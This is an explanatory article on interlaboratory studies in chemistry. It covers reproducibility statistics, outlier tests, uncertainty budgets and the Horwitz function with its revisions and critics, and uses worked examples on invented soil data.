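# How much competent laboratories disagree, and what that predicts for AI evaluators

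## What an interlaboratory study measures

In an interlaboratory study, several laboratories measure the same material and an organiser compares their results. The organiser prepares a batch of milk powder, soil or steel, checks that it is uniform and stable, divides it into portions and sends one or more to each laboratory. Because the portions are practically identical, differences in the results come from the laboratories and their methods. Regulators, traders and courts need to know how large these differences usually are, because they usually have only one laboratory's result. The same question arises whenever several organisations test the same object, such as an AI model, but analytical chemistry and metrology (the science of measurement) have worked on it for much longer.

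The laboratories must first agree on what they are measuring, which metrologists call the measurand. The *measurand* entry in the field's official vocabulary, kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". In one of its examples, the measurand is a steel rod's length at 20 °C. The rod is longer at 23 °C, so a laboratory that measures it at that temperature without error will still report the wrong value unless it corrects for the temperature.

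Chemists have the same problem when they define a quantity loosely. "Lead in soil" names only a substance and a place, so it could mean the total lead in dry soil or the smaller amount that a particular acid dissolves out of it. Horwitz (1994) points out in *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies* that for moisture or boiling range, the method itself defines the quantity. Every definition of a quantity leaves some detail unspecified. JCGM (2012) calls the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity.

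### Three kinds of study

Chemists have long used the terms "round robin", "ring test" and "intercalibration" loosely for interlaboratory studies, and may mean quite different exercises by them. William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, prepared the 1994 nomenclature for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which wanted to replace those terms with names that show a study's purpose.

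In a collaborative trial, every laboratory follows the same written method exactly, and the organiser is judging the method. If the results scatter widely, the method is not good enough for its purpose, or its instructions leave too much to the analyst. The final report usually gives no information about the participants' skill. IUPAC calls this a method-performance study. The *method performance study* entry in its online dictionary, the Gold Book, now advises against the term "collaborative study", though much of the literature uses it.

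The organiser of a proficiency test judges the laboratories instead. Each laboratory normally works unsupervised with a method it chooses, and the organiser scores its result against criteria fixed beforehand. This scoring is the core of the definition in the IUPAC Gold Book's entry on *proficiency testing*. A common score, z, is the difference between the laboratory's result and the assigned value, divided by a standard deviation that the organiser has chosen for the purpose. One bad score proves little because, according to Horwitz's 1994 nomenclature, about 1 result in 20 will fall more than two standard deviations from the mean by chance alone.

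National metrology institutes, the bodies that maintain each country's measurement standards, test one another in key comparisons. The rules are in *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The protocol for a key comparison specifies what to measure, how to handle the circulating object and how to report results, but each institute chooses how to carry out the measurement. Each institute reports a value, a standard uncertainty and the main components of that uncertainty. The organisers derive a reference value and then a degree of equivalence for each participant, which is the difference between its value and the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that difference. A key comparison therefore tests both an institute's value and its estimate of that value's uncertainty. A collaborative trial does not need those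 estimates, because its purpose is to measure the spread of the results.

### Splitting the spread in two

When one analyst measures the same material twice, with the same instrument and procedure and within a short time, the two results still differ a little. The standard deviation of results under these unchanged conditions is the repeatability standard deviation, s_r. Each laboratory also tends to run somewhat high or somewhat low compared with the others, because of its calibration, its equipment or its habits. This offset is the laboratory effect, and s_L is the standard deviation of the offsets across laboratories. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, describes single results from different laboratories, and so it contains both. If the two sources are independent, their variances add:

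s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

An example shows how to get all three from data. Suppose four laboratories each analyse two portions of the same soil for lead. The results below, in milligrams per kilogram, are invented, and all figures derived from them here are the author's own calculations.

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
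| B | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| D | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 0.4 |

The differences within each laboratory give s_r. For duplicates, s_r = √(Σd²/2n), where d is the difference between a laboratory's two results and n is the number of laboratories. The formula includes the 2 because the difference between two results has twice the variance of one result. Here the squared differences sum to 0.40, so s_r² = 0.40/8 = 0.05 and s_r = 0.22.

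The laboratory averages have a standard deviation of 0.78 and a variance of 0.613, but some of that variance is repeatability noise. Averaging two results halves the repeatability variance, to 0.025. Subtracting this from 0.613 gives s_L² = 0.588 and s_L = 0.77. Adding the full repeatability variance, 0.050, to s_L² gives s_R² = 0.638 and s_R = 0.80. Relative to the overall mean of 10.0, the repeatability relative standard deviation (RSD_r) is 2.2% and the reproducibility relative standard deviation (RSD_R) is 8.0%.

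Over 90% of the variance in this example comes from the laboratory effect. The analyst in laboratory C sees two results only 0.2 apart and cannot tell from them that both lie about 1 mg/kg above the general mean. More replicates would not help much. If every laboratory averaged a hundred of them, the standard deviation between laboratories would fall only from 0.80 to 0.77. The laboratory effect's share of the variance is somewhat larger here than usual. By a rule of thumb in Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Method-Performance Studies*, the within-laboratory standard deviation is about half of s_R, which would make the laboratory effect three quarters of the variance.

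The subtraction can give a negative s_L² when the laboratory averages happen to lie closer together than expected from the spread of the replicates. By convention, s_L is then set to zero and s_R equal to s_r. Replicates from a single run share one calibration and one day's conditions, so Horwitz's 1994 nomenclature calls them an often "over-optimistic" guide to a laboratory's own variability. If each laboratory does all its work in one run, the study cannot separate a lasting offset from an error specific to that run, and s_L includes both.

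### How far apart two results may be

Most users of a measurement want to know whether two results conflict. To judge this, chemists multiply the standard deviations by 2.8. The repeatability limit, r = 2.8 × s_r, is the difference that two results from the same laboratory should exceed only about 5% of the time. The reproducibility limit, R = 2.8 × s_R, is the equivalent for single results from two different laboratories. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the factor is 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, which is rounded to 2.8.

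In the soil example, r is 0.63 mg/kg and R is 2.2 mg/kg. A laboratory that gets 9.5 and then 10.5 on the same soil should look for a mistake, because the difference is larger than r. The same difference between a seller's laboratory and a buyer's needs no explanation, because it is smaller than R. The two results furthest apart in the table, 11.1 from laboratory C and 9.0 from laboratory D, are also just within R.

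### The IUPAC protocol

A real trial needs more than four laboratories. The standard design dates from a workshop in Geneva in May 1987, where 27 participants agreed on the minimum requirements. *Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Collaborative Studies* (Horwitz, 1988) set these out, and the 1995 protocol revised them lightly. At least eight laboratories must report on each material. Organisers may use as few as five only if eight are impossible to find, for instance because the instruments are very expensive. They also need at least five materials, each a combination of substance, surrounding matter and concentration, or three if the trial concerns a single specification level in one kind of sample.

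Even eight laboratories give only a rough estimate of the spread between laboratories. If laboratory averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate with four laboratories, and from 0.66 to 2.0 times with eight (author's own calculation). A single trial with the minimum of eight laboratories can therefore understate the real spread by half.

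The protocol also guards against analysts adjusting their results. An analyst who knows that two portions are identical may repeat a measurement that looks out of line, or round the results towards each other, which makes s_r too small. The organiser therefore sends either blind duplicates under separate codes or a split level, which the protocol ranks higher. A split level is two samples whose concentrations differ by a few percent at most, so an analyst who recognises the pair still cannot know exactly how far apart the results should be. The protocol accepts known duplicates only where these designs are impractical.

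The organiser next checks for outliers, first by asking laboratories with suspect values whether something went wrong, because finding an actual mistake is much better than deleting a number on statistical grounds. The organiser then runs two tests in sequence on each material. Cochran's test checks for a laboratory with unusually poor repeatability, using the largest within-laboratory variance as a share of the total. With eight laboratories and duplicates, the organiser removes a laboratory whose share exceeds 73.6%, according to the critical values in the *Protocol for the design, conducts and interpretation of collaborative studies*, in the version adopted by the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV). Grubbs' test checks for a laboratory whose average is too far from the rest. Its statistic is the percentage by which the standard deviation of the averages drops when the organiser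 leaves that laboratory out. The organiser repeats the tests until they flag nothing more, or until another removal would take out more than two ninths of the laboratories, which allows one removal out of eight and two out of nine.

Removing outliers makes the published spread smaller than the raw one, and under Grubbs' test it always does. In the soil example the tests would remove no laboratories, but if the organiser dropped laboratory C anyway, s_R would fall by a third, from 0.80 to 0.53. The revised rules also make removal easier by testing at the 2.5% level instead of the 1% level used in the 1988 version. For eight laboratories with duplicates, this lowered the Cochran threshold from 79.4% to 73.6%.

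Horwitz's 1995 protocol calls for estimates both before and after outliers are removed, but its model table of results counts the laboratories "retained after eliminating outliers", so readers mostly see the trimmed figures. These fairly describe the method in laboratories that have it under control. A customer who picks a laboratory without knowing whether it does faces something closer to the spread before outliers are removed. Key comparisons are stricter, since BIPM's rules generally do not let an institute withdraw its result.

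CIPAC's *Format for the Presentation of the Summary of the Results*, which pesticide chemists use, has a line for each of these statistics. Its last line is for the RSD_R predicted by the Horwitz function, an empirical rule that uses only concentration.

### Stated uncertainty

A laboratory working alone cannot observe s_R, because it has only its own results. It must estimate how wrong they might be from what it knows about its procedure. Its stated uncertainty is the standard uncertainty it reports. Laboratories usually arrive at this figure through an uncertainty budget, which JCGM defines as a statement of the uncertainty, its components, and how they were calculated and combined.

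Eurachem's *Example A1* (2012), from a widely used guide by a European network of analytical chemists, works through a very simple case. An analyst dissolves about 100 mg of pure cadmium and makes the solution up to 100 mL, to serve as a calibration standard. The concentration in milligrams per litre is 1000 × m × P / V, where m is the mass in milligrams, P the purity and V the volume in millilitres. The budget takes each input in turn:

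- **Purity.** The supplier's certificate gives 0.9999 ± 0.0001 without saying how likely the values in that range are. The analyst assumes that all are equally likely, which means dividing the half-width by √3, and gets a standard uncertainty of 0.000058.
- **Mass.** The balance shows 100.28 mg. Its calibration certificate and the manufacturer's advice suggest 0.05 mg.
- **Volume.** The flask's tolerance contributes 0.04 mL. Ten trial fillings, each weighed, have a standard deviation of 0.02 mL. The room may be up to 4 °C warmer or cooler than the flask's calibration temperature, which adds 0.05 mL. The square root of the summed squares is 0.07 mL.

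The uncertainties of the three inputs, as fractions of their values, are 0.000058, 0.0005 and 0.0007. Combining them by the same root-sum-of-squares rule gives 0.0009, or 0.9 mg/L on a concentration of 1002.7 mg/L. The analyst doubles this to get the expanded uncertainty and reports 1002.7 ± 1.8 mg/L.

Only one of the five numbers behind this result, the scatter of the trial fillings, came from repeated measurements in the laboratory. JCGM's vocabulary calls that a Type A evaluation. The other four are Type B, which covers certificates, manufacturers' limits and experience. The budget also assumes that the analyst strictly follows the supplier's cleaning procedure, so it includes nothing for oxide on the surface of the metal. An analyst who cleans the metal badly will make a solution weaker than its label states, and every sample measured against it will read too high. Neither replicates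 nor the budget will reveal this error, but anyone who compares that laboratory with others will see it as a laboratory effect.

The interval extending two standard uncertainties either side of a result has about 95% coverage if the combined errors are roughly normal. A laboratory that reports this interval asserts that the true value lies inside it with 95% probability, given the information it had and the distributions it assumed. JCGM calls this a coverage interval and advises against "confidence interval" because that term has another meaning in statistics. The assertion is about the measurand, but it also implies a prediction about other laboratories. If two laboratories have complete uncertainty budgets, independent errors and the same standard uncertainty u, their results should differ by more than 2.8u only about one time in twenty.

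Interlaboratory studies can check that prediction. Suppose each of the four soil laboratories had stated a standard uncertainty of 0.3 mg/kg for its average. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.78 mg/kg, so those uncertainties would explain only about 15% of the variance between the averages. Metrologists call the unexplained part dark uncertainty. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns that leaving out important sources of uncertainty can harm the compatibility of results, but a laboratory can list only the sources it has thought of.

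According to Eurachem's *Task Views* page, laboratories following the network's guide can also use data from a method's validation instead of a detailed model. If a laboratory resembles those in a collaborative trial, it can adopt the trial's s_R as its own uncertainty and so account for laboratory effects without knowing their causes.

### What competence does and does not cover

"Competent" has more than one meaning in this literature. It can mean accredited, typically to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. That standard requires a laboratory to evaluate its uncertainty and identify the major sources. "Competent" can also mean experienced, as when a trial's organisers admit only recognised specialists in a technique. The national institutes are at the top of the scale, and BIPM reserves its worldwide key comparisons for laboratories with the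 "highest technical competence and experience".

A laboratory can satisfy any of these descriptions and still run 10% high. According to Horwitz's nomenclature, accreditation audits do not always include a demonstration on test materials, and some check only the paperwork. The deeper reason is that systematic error stays the same from one replicate to the next, so careful, repeated work reduces the random scatter the analyst can see but not the systematic error. A laboratory can correct that error only once it knows about it, which normally requires something from outside, such as a reference material or another laboratory's results. Competent people also make different reasonable choices about which acid to use, whose calibration standard to buy or how to correct for losses during analysis, and they are largely free to do so in proficiency tests and key comparisons.

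A reproducibility figure describes laboratories like those that took part, so the choice of participants also matters. *Interlaboratory Comparisons* (Guthrie, 2007) distinguishes studies of the random variation across a population of laboratories from studies of the systematic differences within a fixed set. In a trial of a common food test, the participants represent hundreds of other laboratories. When a technique is so specialised that every laboratory able to perform it takes part, there is no wider population to generalise to, and under the IUPAC protocol the organiser computes the standard deviation by dividing by n instead of n − 1. Horwitz's nomenclature adds that figures from such a closed group may not hold for laboratories that enter the field later.

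## The Horwitz curve: how much disagreement to expect at each concentration

Collaborative trials are expensive, and most people who rely on a measurement will never see one for the exact method and material they care about. In 1980 William Horwitz, L. R. Kamps and K. W. Boyer published a rule that predicts the reproducibility standard deviation from the concentration of the substance alone, regardless of what the substance is, the material containing it or how the laboratories measure it. Chemists still use the rule to judge new methods and score laboratories, though some think it is unsuitable for either purpose.

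Horwitz found the rule by compiling old trials, mostly on food. Massart, Smeyers-Verbeke and Vander Heyden describe the collection in a tutorial in the magazine LCGC Europe. Concentrations ranged from a few percent, for salt in food, down to parts per billion, for aflatoxin M1, a mould toxin found in milk. The trials also covered drug formulations, antibiotics in animal feed and pesticide residues. Each material in a trial supplied one data point, made up of its average concentration and RSD_R. The RSD_R rose steadily as the concentration fell, largely regardless of the substance or technique.

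### The rule

The Horwitz function is

s_R = 0.02 c^0.8495

where c is the mass fraction, meaning the mass of the substance divided by the mass of the sample. A pure substance has c = 1, a substance at 1% has c = 0.01, and one part per million (1 ppm, or 1 mg/kg) is c = 10⁻⁶. The result s_R is also a mass fraction. Dividing both sides by c and multiplying by 100 gives the relative form, which is easier to remember:

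RSD_R = 2 c^(−0.1505) percent

The number 0.1505 in the exponent is half the base-10 logarithm of 2, so the relative standard deviation doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold. In absolute terms the laboratories' results move closer together, but more slowly than the concentration falls, and a hundredfold drop in c cuts s_R only fiftyfold.

The table shows the author's own calculations of the rule's predictions. The fourth column gives the reproducibility limit, 2.8 times RSD_R. The last column uses a version of the rule modified in 2000, which is explained below.

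| Concentration | c | Predicted RSD_R | Reproducibility limit, as % of the value | RSD_R, modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure substance | 1 | 2.0% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10⁻¹ | 2.8% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 10⁻² | 4.0% | 11% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 5.7% | 16% | 5.7% |
| 100 ppm | 10⁻⁴ | 8.0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| 10 ppm | 10⁻⁵ | 11% | 32% | 11% |
| 1 ppm | 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 45% | 16% |
| 100 ppb | 10⁻⁷ | 23% | 63% | 22% |
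| 10 ppb | 10⁻⁸ | 32% | 90% | 22% |
| 1 ppb | 10⁻⁹ | 45% | 127% | 22% |

At 1 ppm, then, one laboratory may report 0.8 mg/kg and another 1.2 mg/kg for the same material, using the same written method, even if neither has made a mistake. At 1 ppb the original rule allows two results to differ by more than the whole amount present, but later data showed that the rule fails at that concentration.

Chemists often plot the relative standard deviation against the logarithm of concentration, once above zero and once mirrored below it. The two lines spread apart at low concentrations like the bell of a trumpet, so the plot is called the "Horwitz trumpet". IUPAC's *Horwitz equation* (2021) calls the relationship empirical and says that it gives the standard deviation "to be expected for typical measurements", where the word "typical" matters a good deal in arguments about how to use the equation.

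### How well the data fit

Michael Thompson, a chemist at Birkbeck College in London, has done much of the later work on the function. In *The Horwitz Function Revisited* (1997), he and P. J. Lowthian tested it on 7,502 observations that Horwitz had compiled from trials between 1915 and 1995. The data fit the function well at concentrations above about 10 ppb. Below that, laboratories agreed more closely than it predicted.

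*The amazing Horwitz function* (2004), a Royal Society of Chemistry technical brief that Thompson edited, uses over 4,000 results up to 1996 and reports that the best-fitting exponent between 10 ppb and 10% is closer to 0.824 than to Horwitz's 0.8495. The full fitted equation, from 1997, is s_R = 0.0166 c^0.824. Few users would notice the difference. At a concentration of 1%, the fitted equation predicts a relative standard deviation of 3.7%, compared with Horwitz's 4.0%, and at 1 ppm it predicts 19%, compared with his 16% (author's own calculations).

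Individual trials fall much further from the line than that. The brief puts the uncertainty of a single RSD_R at about ±30%, because a typical trial has only 10 to 20 participants, and attributes about half of the scatter around the line to this uncertainty. For normally distributed results, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 24% of its value with ten laboratories and 16% with twenty (author's own calculation), so errors of 30% are not rare and the brief's figure is plausible. The rest of the scatter comes from real differences in precision. Some methods are more precise than others, and precision also varies within a method, especially at concentrations less than about 50 times its detection limit (the smallest amount it can reliably distinguish from none).

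Plots of the function can make it look more accurate than it is. Chemists usually plot the logarithm of s_R against the logarithm of concentration over six or more powers of ten, and any measurement whose error is very roughly proportional to the amount will give a good straight line on such a plot. A method twice as imprecise as the function predicts lies only 0.3 of a unit above a line that rises by five units or more, so the difference is hard to see. The strong evidence for the rule comes from the relative standard deviations. The function predicts that these rise only from 2% for a pure substance to 16% at 1 ppm, so a factor of two is easy to see.

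### The two ends of the curve

A method with a relative standard deviation of 45% is nearly useless, which helps explain why the function fails at 1 ppb. If the standard deviation is a third of the concentration, zero lies three standard deviations below the average result. If it is much larger, a laboratory cannot be sure that the substance is there. Thompson and Lowthian found that results at very low concentrations clustered around s_R = c/3, and they took this ratio as the limit for a usable method. Horwitz had reported in 1996 that results from pesticide trials at low concentrations varied less than his function predicted.

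Thompson (2000), in *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations*, examined newer trials to see whether the pattern had continued. He used nine studies of mycotoxins (mould toxins such as the aflatoxins), covering 47 materials. Nearly all the points fell below the Horwitz function. They followed the line s_R = 0.22c, meaning that laboratories disagreed by about 22% whatever the concentration. Apart from a few outliers, the points scattered around this line about as much as would be expected by chance with small panels.

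The function is also slightly pessimistic at the other end. Above about 10%, trials agree better than it predicts, and Thompson represented their trend by s_R = 0.01 c^0.5. His modified function joins the three pieces:

- s_R = 0.22 c, if c is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ (120 ppb)
- s_R = 0.02 c^0.8495, if c is between 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.138
- s_R = 0.01 c^0.5, if c is above 0.138 (13.8%)

The boundaries are where the curves cross, so the predicted standard deviation does not jump at either one. Thompson proposed the function subject to review because agreement between laboratories at the lowest concentrations had been improving, and he could not tell whether it was still improving.

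### Trials seventy years apart

The Royal Society of Chemistry brief reports that trials from the 1920s and the 1990s fall on the same curve, even though chemists had gained mass spectrometers and automated chromatography since the 1920s, when they relied heavily on weighing and titration. Thompson and Lowthian likewise found no consequential improvement across the eighty years of their data. New instruments let laboratories measure far smaller amounts, but at a given concentration laboratories still disagreed by about as much as before.

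The rule has also fit data from outside food chemistry. In a 2002 study, laboratories analysed a volcanic glass with microprobes, instruments that examine a tiny spot on a solid. One technique used a laser to vaporise a few micrograms of the glass and a mass spectrometer to analyse the vapour, and another used a beam of electrons. When the researchers plotted the reproducibility standard deviation of each element against its concentration, the points lay close to the Horwitz curve. A study of one material cannot show that the rule holds throughout geochemistry, but it suggests that the curve is not peculiar to food samples or wet chemistry.

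A later check on food data complicates the claim of constancy. In *The ‘Horwitz ratio’*, Thompson and Wood (2014) collected the food trials reported between 1990 and 2000 and kept the 95 that met the IUPAC protocol's minimum size, which gave 782 values of s_R. Between 0.1 ppm and 10% they fitted s_R = 0.039 c^0.8891, which is significantly higher than Horwitz's line. The table compares the three equations (author's own calculations).

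| Concentration | Horwitz function | 1997 fit | Food trials, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| 100 ppm | 8.0% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1 ppm | 16% | 19% | 18% |

At 1 ppm little has changed, but at a concentration of 10% the newer trials show nearly twice the predicted disagreement. Laboratories may not have become worse, because average disagreement would also rise if organisers in the 1990s were testing more difficult methods than their predecessors. A regression across 95 different trials cannot separate the two explanations, but the result does rule out any general improvement in that decade's food trials. Below 0.1 ppm, disagreement in the same data was close to a constant 22% of the concentration, as in Thompson's modified function. In the older trials it was a third of the concentration, so the lowest concentrations are an exception to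 the constancy over time.

Thompson and Wood were mainly interested in the ratio s_R/s_r, which compares the disagreement between laboratories with one laboratory's own scatter. Its median was close to 2.0, in line with Horwitz's rule of thumb. They could test 50 trials for a trend in the ratio with concentration, and 44 showed no significant trend. Both kinds of spread therefore grow together as the concentration falls, and the laboratory effect continues to account for about three quarters of the variance.

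Trace elements were an exception. Compared with the other kinds of analysis, their s_r was 0.78 times as large and their s_R was 1.44 times as large. If s_R/s_r is 2 for the other analyses, it is about 3.7 for trace elements, and the laboratory effect accounts for more than 90% of the variance (author's own calculation), much as in the invented soil example. Thompson and Wood explain that instruments carry out most of the analysis, so replicates agree well, while contamination and variable losses of the element differ between laboratories.

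### HorRat

In practice, the function mainly serves as a benchmark for new methods. The HorRat is the observed reproducibility standard deviation divided by the one the function predicts. Some chemists expand the name to "Horwitz ratio", which can be confused with Thompson and Wood's s_R/s_r.

In the soil example, the four laboratories' results averaged 10.0 mg/kg of lead, with a reproducibility standard deviation of 0.80 mg/kg. At that concentration, a mass fraction of 10⁻⁵, the Horwitz curve predicts an RSD_R of 11.3%, or 1.13 mg/kg. The HorRat is therefore 0.80/1.13, or 0.71 (author's own calculation), which means the laboratories agree somewhat better than is usual at that concentration.

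Most bodies reject a method whose HorRat is above 2. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, applies that limit where the maximum permitted level of a substance is at least 0.1 mg/kg, according to a validation guide from Japan's agriculture ministry, MAFF (2025). For lower levels it caps RSD_R at 44%, twice Thompson's 22%. For a pure substance, however, the limit is 4%, which is twice Horwitz's 2% and four times Thompson's 1%, so Codex has in effect adopted Thompson's modification only at low concentrations.

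Organisers also distrust a very low HorRat. The laboratories might have agreed so closely because few took part or because the analysts knew beforehand how much of the substance to expect. In *Horwitz Ratio (HorRat)*, Haustein proposed bands for trials of pesticide products on behalf of DAPA, a German group of pesticide analysts. A value from 0.3 to 1 is fully acceptable, a value below 0.3 or between 1 and 2 needs a reasonable explanation, and a value above 2 is unacceptable. A reply published by CIPAC supports these bands and adds that AOAC International, the association behind many official food methods, now accepts the same ones. The older lower bound was 0.5, but some groups of laboratories had gone below it simply because they were good.

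These bands don't fit well with the curve, which follows the middle of the data. About half of all sound trials should therefore have a HorRat above 1, and under the DAPA proposal each of those would need an explanation for being slightly worse than typical.

HorRat values from small trials are also imprecise. With eight laboratories, the true standard deviation can be as much as twice the estimate, so an observed HorRat of 1.0 on one material is compatible with a true value of 2, the rejection limit. A method whose true HorRat is 2.5 would fall below 2 on a single material about a quarter of the time (author's own calculation). Testing five or more materials helps, and several values near 2 are more informative than one value slightly above it.

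### Scoring laboratories with the curve

Several proficiency-testing schemes also use the Horwitz function to set the standard deviation in the z-score, on the grounds that it represents the precision users need. If they used the actual spread of the results, most participants would pass every time, however badly they did as a group. By convention, a score within ±2 is satisfactory and one beyond ±3 requires action.

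Which laboratories pass can depend on the choice of function. Thompson's example is a round of FAPAS, a British proficiency scheme for food laboratories, on aflatoxin M1 in milk. The assigned value was 0.572 ppb. At that level, the original function gives a standard deviation of 0.281 ppb and the modified one gives 0.126 ppb. The participants' actual robust standard deviation (one that outliers hardly affect) was 0.19 ppb. A laboratory that reported 0.95 ppb, about two thirds too high, would have a z-score of 1.3 under the original function and 3.0 under the modified one (author's own calculation). All but one of the plotted results were comfortably satisfactory under the original function, compared with about 81% under the modified one.

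Whether these laboratories did better or worse than expected therefore depends on which function is used. The ratio of actual to predicted spread is 0.68 with the original function and 1.5 with the modified one, so the spread was either about a third smaller than predicted or 50% larger.

AAFCO's *Mycotoxins 2018* (2018), a presentation to the Association of American Feed Control Officials, reviewed the association's own tests, which used Thompson's modified function. For mycotoxins, 14.4% of the scores were action signals. The reviewers fitted a new line to 137 data points from 13 samples and got RSD_R = 21 c^(−0.0271) percent, which gives about 37% at 1 ppb and 31% at 1 ppm (author's own calculations). If the same results were scored against that line, action signals would fall to 6.0% and compliant results would rise from 72.5% to 89.5%.

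No laboratory would have improved. The presentation describes the choice as "do we inform or do we instruct?" and recommends the new line, refitted every couple of years. Refitting would keep the criterion realistic, but would also relax it whenever the laboratories got worse. The modified function did not need this adjustment for most other feed and pet food analyses. When AAFCO plotted 6,821 data points from about 65 samples against it, the points clustered around the curve.

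### A trend across methods

The Horwitz curve describes the median disagreement across many methods, each tested in a trial where every laboratory followed the same instructions, usually after the organiser had removed outliers. Laboratories can agree more closely than the curve predicts, and the curve does not show how a single method behaves as the concentration changes. It also covers only methods that reached a trial. According to the LCGC Europe tutorial, chemists study a method intensively before putting it through a trial, and methods that are hard to control or that work too near their detection limits are never put through one.

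A single method usually follows a curve of a different shape. Near zero, its error is mostly constant instrument noise, and at higher concentrations the error grows in proportion to the amount. One simple formula that combines the two is s² = a² + (bc)², where s is the standard deviation, c the concentration, a the noise and b the relative error at high concentrations. An invented method with a = 0.01 mg/kg and b = 10% has a relative standard deviation of 10% at 1 mg/kg, 14% at 0.1 mg/kg and 100% at 0.01 mg/kg, where the Horwitz function gives 16%, 23% and 32% (author's own calculations). The method is more precise than the function predicts at the two higher concentrations but useless at the lowest. Laboratories would switch to a more sensitive method before reaching that point, so such large errors hardly appear in the compiled data.

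Thompson recommends functions of this general kind for individual methods. His 2012 paper *The Characteristic Function, a Method-Specific Alternative to the Horwitz Function* calls the Horwitz function "imperfectly adaptable" to this purpose, mainly because it does not include a detection limit.

A curve fitted to many substances together can be much flatter than the curve for any one of them. Souza and Nogueira (2021), in *Predicted standard deviation of proficiency testing performance in animal nutrition methods*, fitted a separate curve for each substance to over ten years of Brazilian tests, in which about 130 laboratories analysed animal feeds and forage by methods of their own choice. Each curve was a power law like Horwitz's but much steeper. The exponent for RSD_R ranged from −0.38 for iron to −0.61 for acid detergent fibre, against Horwitz's −0.15. For zinc, the fitted RSD_R was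 4.3% at a concentration of 0.1%, slightly lower than Horwitz's 5.6%, but at 10 ppm it was 28.5%, more than twice his 11.2%.

Pesticide residues depart from the Horwitz function in the opposite direction. *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in pesticide residue analysis* compared 869 relative standard deviations with the function. In fatty foods of animal origin, disagreement grew as the concentration fell, as Horwitz would predict. In fruit, vegetables and grain, it stayed at 25% from 10 mg/kg down to 1 µg/kg. Under the original function, that constant 25% would give a HorRat of 2.2 at the top of the range and 0.55 at the bottom (author's own calculation), so the same relative precision would be rated a failure at high concentrations and excellent at low ones.

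An average over many kinds of pesticide data hides such differences. *Examination of proficiency and control recovery data from analyses for pesticide residues* (Horwitz, Jackson and Chirtel, 2001) covers more than 100,000 records of how much of a known amount of pesticide laboratories recovered. The overall relative standard deviation was 17% at about 0.1 mg/kg, for an average apparent HorRat of 0.8. The function predicted disagreement well for pesticide analysis in general, but would have predicted it poorly for lettuce at 10 mg/kg.

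The Horwitz curve does not apply to some quantities. Souza and Nogueira list colour, density and viscosity, which are not concentrations, and enzymes and polymers, which are not single well-defined substances. The curve also may not apply to moisture, ash and fibre, which are defined by the method used to measure them. For such quantities, disagreement depends heavily on how closely laboratories follow the procedure, as well as on concentration.

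### The dispute over its use

Linsinger and Josephs made the best-known case against the equation in a 2006 article, *Limitations of the application of the Horwitz equation*. They argued that chemists misapply it when they treat it as a quality standard. The equation summarises how well laboratories agreed in past trials, which doesn't show how well they should agree or how well a given laboratory performs. Thompson published a rebuttal the following year.

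Thompson had argued in earlier papers for using the function as a standard, on the grounds that methods evolve towards fitness for purpose "by a kind of natural selection". Users drop methods that are too imprecise for them and have no reason to pay for much more precision than they need. If so, the typical precision of the methods still in use is evidence of what users need. He did not claim that this holds everywhere. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry brief, some applications need much higher accuracy, and laboratories can evidently achieve it. He modified the function because he saw that it was too lenient for mycotoxins.

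The disagreement is about whether the precision that users have put up with is the precision they need. Sometimes it may be, but the curve alone cannot settle that. A regulator who must decide whether milk exceeds a legal limit for aflatoxin can work out the tolerable error from the limit and the harm a wrong decision would do, and the answer need not be 22%. Thompson also conceded in a 2012 paper that HorRat has shortcomings as a criterion of fitness for purpose. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, but HorRat can still serve as a warning sign. If a method does twice as badly as is typical at its concentration, an organiser has good reason to look for a fault, whatever precision the users need. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Appendix III. Amendments to the Procedural Manual* keeps this use as a fallback. An assessor first compares a new method with existing ones and,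 if there are none, can use values calculated from the Horwitz equation.

The weakest use of the equation is to state a laboratory's own uncertainty. The LCGC Europe tutorial suggests using the predicted standard deviation as a "best guess" when s_R is unknown, and doubles it to get a 95% interval. The reply published by CIPAC says that Codex and Australia's accreditation body both accept uncertainties stated this way. The figure allows for laboratory effects but contains no information about the laboratory reporting it. A careful laboratory and a careless one, each measuring 1 mg/kg of the same substance, would both state a standard uncertainty of 16%, and a customer could not tell from their reports which result to trust.

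## Proposed explanations of the Horwitz curve

The 2004 Royal Society of Chemistry brief described the exponent in the Horwitz function as unexplained. Several people had made conjectures, but nobody had derived it from basic principles. The brief left open whether the curve reflects a physical law or has "a psychological basis" in how chemists judge what is good enough.

A complete explanation must account for three findings. The standard deviation follows a power law with an exponent near 0.85 over at least six orders of magnitude of concentration, for very different substances and techniques. Seventy years of better instruments have hardly changed this relationship. Most of the disagreement is a laboratory effect.

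### Counting statistics

Relative counting error, like the Horwitz curve, rises as a substance gets scarcer, but it rises too fast to explain the curve. If an instrument counts n particles that arrive independently, the count has a standard deviation of √n and a relative standard deviation of 1/√n. Diluting the sample a hundredfold therefore increases the relative error by a factor of √100, or tenfold, whereas Horwitz found that it only doubles. If counting error were 2% for a pure substance, it would be 2,000% at 1 ppm, while the Horwitz function gives 16% (author's own calculation).

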